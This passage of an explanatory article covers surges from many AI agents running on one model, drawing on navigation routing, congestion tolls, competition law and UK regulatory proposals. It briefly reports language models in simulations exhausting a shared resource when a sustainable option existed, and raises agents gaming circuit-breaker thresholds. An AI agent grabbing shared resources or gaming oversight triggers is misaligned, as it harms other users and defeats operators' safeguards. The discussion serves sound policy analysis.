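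The larger a company's share of the agents, the more of the benefit stays with its own clients. Suppose a company runs 4,000 of the 10,000 agents and draws exactly 400 of them, while the other 6,000 keep their pairwise correlation of 0.01. The standard deviation of total demand falls from about 300 to about 180. Rivals' clients, who make up 60% of the crowd, share this improvement without contributing to it. A company with 80% of the agents would keep most of the benefit for its own clients. Monoculture makes surges more likely, but the dominant company is also the one best able to prevent them and with the most reason to do so.

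When several companies draw names, each has an incentive to draw a few more than its share. If one draws 500 instead of 400, more of its clients get served and everyone shares the overload. Reid and colleagues argue that voluntary restraint fails because less restrained agents take whatever the others leave. They cite simulations of fishing and grazing in which language models with neutral instructions usually exhausted the resource quickly, although a sustainable strategy was available. They propose that the shared platform set prices or quotas.

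A company could also spread its agents by giving them different information, which is why warning only some of the drivers shortened trips in the two-road experiment. Agents that read the previous day's travel times chose the less crowded road about 70% of the time, and warned agents chose it only 4% of the time. If 30% of the agents get the warning, the share choosing that road should be

0.3 × 4% + 0.7 × 70% ≈ 50%

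In groups of 50, trips were in fact shortest when 12 agents got the warning, though the splits were less even than this calculation predicts. But a company that did this would be giving some of its own clients a misleading forecast. The change also has to be gradual. When the researchers replaced the warning with travel times for all 50 agents at once, nearly all moved to the other road the same day, and trips took several rounds to improve.

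### What navigation companies have learned

Navigation companies have advised large numbers of drivers for years, and they face the same choice between serving each user and spreading drivers across routes. *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services* (Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2024) simulated the morning rush hour in Florence, Milan and Rome. Some drivers followed routes from Google Maps, TomTom, Bing Maps or Mapbox, and the rest took roughly the fastest route, with some random error. When every driver followed the same service, the number of road segments in use fell by 12–14% in Florence, 4–7% in Milan and 10–14% in Rome.

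Concentrating drivers on fewer roads did not always make traffic worse. In Milan, the services moved drivers onto major roads that had been lightly used. Carbon dioxide emissions there were 19–22% lower when every driver followed Google Maps or TomTom than when none did. In Rome, the services sent more drivers onto roads that were already busy. Emissions there were lowest when 20–70% of drivers followed the advice, depending on the service. When every driver followed it, emissions were 9% higher with Bing Maps and 2% higher with Google Maps than when none did.

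Using several services at once gave similar results, presumably because their routes overlapped by 76% on average. TomTom's fuel-saving option did not solve the problem either, because it also picks a good route for one driver at a time.

The simulated routes were based on typical traffic. Routes based on live reports can cause a different problem. In *Routing Apps May Deteriorate Performance in Traffic Networks*, Bianchin and Pasqualetti (2020) showed mathematically that drivers who follow real-time advice may keep switching between highways, which moves the congestion back and forth. They propose limiting how fast drivers react to congestion. A company that runs agents could slow its agents' reactions similarly by letting only some of them respond to each update.

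Spreading drivers further can mean giving some of them a worse route. Suppose 100 drivers can take either a direct road, where the trip time in minutes is 0.6 times the number of drivers on it, or a bypass that always takes 65 minutes. Left to themselves, all 100 take the direct road, and the trip takes an hour. If an app sends half of them to the bypass, the other half take 30 minutes and the average falls to 47.5. But each driver on the bypass takes five minutes longer than before, and could cut the trip to about 31 minutes by ignoring the app.

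*Understanding congested travel in urban areas*, by Çolak, Lima and González, studied traffic in Boston, San Francisco, Rio de Janeiro, Lisbon and Porto. It found that central routing could cut total travel time significantly by giving moderate weight to the good of other drivers. Drivers sent on alternative routes might lose a few minutes, according to Physics Today's *Centralized routing scheme could relieve traffic congestion* (2016).

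Google has since tested a milder version on real roads, in a six-month trial in ten large US cities (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026, *The power of collaboration*). The researchers picked about 100 congested road segments in each city and changed Google Maps to steer trips away from them, but only when another route took about as long. They switched the whole city between the normal and changed versions from day to day, because if they had rerouted random drivers instead, the comparison group would also have benefited from the lighter traffic.

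Under 2% of trips got a different route. Speeds rose by about 2% on the targeted segments and by 0.35% on all the affected roads, including those that took the extra traffic. People who didn't use Google Maps also benefited. The 0.35% increase saves about six seconds on a half-hour trip, too little for a driver to notice, but Arora and Kreidieh estimate that the rerouting could cut greenhouse gas emissions by thousands of tons per city each year.

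The trial shows that a company can spread a crowd with little inconvenience to each person, as long as near-equal alternatives exist. It didn't test whether drivers would accept a noticeably slower route. Cornacchia and colleagues assume that navigation services optimize for each driver because they can't force drivers to comply. An agent company has more control because its software both makes the decision and carries it out, but its users can still switch to a rival whose agents never wait.

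### Choosing which client goes first

A company that assigns turns must decide which of its own clients goes last. US investment advisers already have this problem when several clients want to sell the same stock. They often combine the orders and give everyone the average price. If five equal orders would sell at $100, $99, $98, $97 and $96, each client gets $98. Advisers may also rotate which client goes first.

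Neither method works in every case. A company can't give each of its users a fifth of a concert seat, and rotation does little for a fan who wanted this particular concert. In a bank run, the clients whose agents withdraw last may lose their savings, so the company can't act in the interest of all of them.

The company might also sell early turns through a premium subscription. It would then earn more when systems were crowded, so it would have less reason to relieve the crowding. Assigning turns by a published random draw avoids this, if outsiders can check the draw.

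### When coordination may break competition law

US and EU law prohibits competing businesses from agreeing to fix the prices they pay or charge. A go-between that organizes such an agreement can be liable too. In 2024 the US Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software recommended rents to competing landlords, allegedly using private data the landlords had shared. RealPage agreed in 2025 to limit its use of such data.

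Suppose 20 rival restaurants use the same purchasing agent. Spreading their orders over the morning to keep the fish market's website working seems harmless, but if the agent holds back half the orders until the price of fish falls, it is acting like a buyers' cartel. The law is less clear about cases in between, since even a delay meant only to protect the website can lower the price when the price responds to demand. Assigning order times at random would probably be legally safer than scheduling them based on the restaurants' budgets and plans. Households that buy for themselves are much less likely to face legal action than businesses.

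Competition law may treat assigning turns to agents more harshly than the surge itself, because it generally requires some form of agreement or coordination. Agents that merely act alike have neither. (Reed and colleagues claim that correlated behavior by people, unlike that of agents, is always intentional, but the funds of August 2007 are a counterexample.) A company that deliberately assigns turns is coordinating the agents. It would be riskier still for several AI companies to agree how many turns each would get, because they would be competitors dividing a market among themselves.

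Such coordination could also look suspicious. Reid and colleagues suggest that marketplaces look for collusion by monitoring correlated responses among supposedly independent participants. This monitoring might also flag copies of one model that respond alike to a price without coordinating.

### Sellers that charge more at busy times

A seller or venue can assign turns to everyone's agents without asking rival AI companies to cooperate. It can also set a price that leads agents to spread out by choice. In 1969 the economist William Vickrey explained how such a price works, using a model of a traffic bottleneck.

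Suppose 6,000 drivers want to cross a bridge at 9:00, and the bridge can take 100 a minute. Getting everyone across takes an hour, so most drivers must be early or late. Each minute early costs a driver 10 cents in inconvenience, and each minute late costs 20 cents. Each minute in a queue also costs 20 cents.

Without a toll, drivers adjust until no arrival time is better than another. They cross between 8:20 and 9:20. The first driver is 40 minutes early and the last is 20 minutes late. Neither queues, but being early or late costs each of them $4. A driver who crosses at 9:00 is on time but has queued for 20 minutes, which also costs $4. The average wait is ten minutes, so the drivers waste 1,000 hours in total.

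Now suppose the bridge charges a toll that rises by 10 cents a minute from zero at 8:20 to $4 at 9:00, then falls by 20 cents a minute to zero at 9:20. Drivers arrive at 100 a minute and nobody queues. Each driver's toll and inconvenience add up to $4, the same as queueing and inconvenience did before, so no driver is worse off. The bridge collects $12,000 in place of the time drivers used to waste.

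Such a charge would suit delegated agents, which can compare 60 prices more easily than a person can. But it also creates a new risk, because the right toll makes every minute equally good for a driver and leaves an agent no reason to prefer one. People would probably scatter, but many copies of one model might all pick the first minute on the list. The venue can prevent this by selling only 100 places for each minute.

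Whether a seller gains from such a charge depends on what it sells. The bridge's operator earns money, and a cloud company can avoid buying servers that it needs for only a few minutes a day. A concert promoter sells every ticket either way, and loses from a surge mainly if the site crashes or fans get angry. Charges, like ticket auctions, favor people with money. The drivers in the example all value their time equally, but someone on a low income might rather queue for 20 minutes than pay $4, and would be worse off unless they got some of the revenue back.

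A charge has one large advantage over a rate limit, because nobody can avoid it by running more agents. Reid and colleagues report that security researchers traced more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, to about 17,000 people. At about 88 agents each, a limit of one request per agent would allow the average person 88 requests. As with ticket accounts, the limit works only if the venue knows who is behind each agent. Reid and colleagues propose tying every agent to a verified person, but no widely trusted organization issues such credentials yet.

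Venues can also use circuit breakers. Reid and colleagues want these to slow traffic in stages before stopping it. They also want the trigger kept secret when agents share a limited resource, so that the agents can't game it. Secrecy would avoid the kind of rush that published thresholds caused in money market funds in 2020, but users might distrust a halt whose rules they can't read.

### What governments have proposed

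A government can require the same restraint from everyone, so that no one gains an advantage by not waiting. Britain, for example, requires car chargers to add a random delay. A manufacturer that added one voluntarily might lose customers to one that didn't, but the law applies to both.

Governments also have a financial reason to act, since they may have to rescue banks or depositors after a run. But the benefits of prevention reach the public over many years, and people seldom notice a crash that didn't happen. US regulators introduced circuit breakers for individual shares only after the crash of 2010.

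Several UK proposals are relevant to correlated agents, which Reed and colleagues put first among the new systemic risks from AI agents. Parliament's Treasury Committee recommended AI-specific stress tests by the end of 2026. Such a test could simulate agents on one model all selling or withdrawing money on the same morning. The Mills Review, carried out for the Financial Conduct Authority, recommended that the regulator use its own AI agents to supervise firms. These agents would look for patterns across the industry as well as within each firm, since a change in a shared model may affect many firms before any single firm can see the problem.

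The UK Treasury can also designate a supplier as a *critical third party* if a failure or disruption of its services could threaten financial stability. Reed and colleagues wrote in July that they expected the Treasury to designate major AI companies by the end of 2026. A designated company has to assess its own risks every year, test how it would cope with severe scenarios and rehearse its response to incidents.

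These duties fit an outage better than a surge. If a model works normally while a million agents using it withdraw money from the same bank, its provider has had no obvious failure or disruption. Regulators may also lack the expertise to spot such risks from the reports they receive. Reed and colleagues suggest requiring the AI companies to analyze the risks, though a company might be slow to report that its own product endangers the financial system.

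National rules also apply only within a country's borders. Many AI providers are foreign, and their governments may object if another country regulates them. A surge can also move between platforms, so a halt on one may only shift it to another. Reid and colleagues find that operators have no forum to arrange a joint halt, and that it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it triggered one. A government could provide the forum and the legal protection, and could exempt simple random draws from competition law. The Gradient Institute's report makes no policy recommendations and leaves the interactions between people's personal agents to future work.

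A rule that applies only to AI companies can't delay every agent, because a user can run an open-source program such as OpenClaw on a home computer and remove any delay that its developers included. A venue that controls admission can still make that agent wait its turn.
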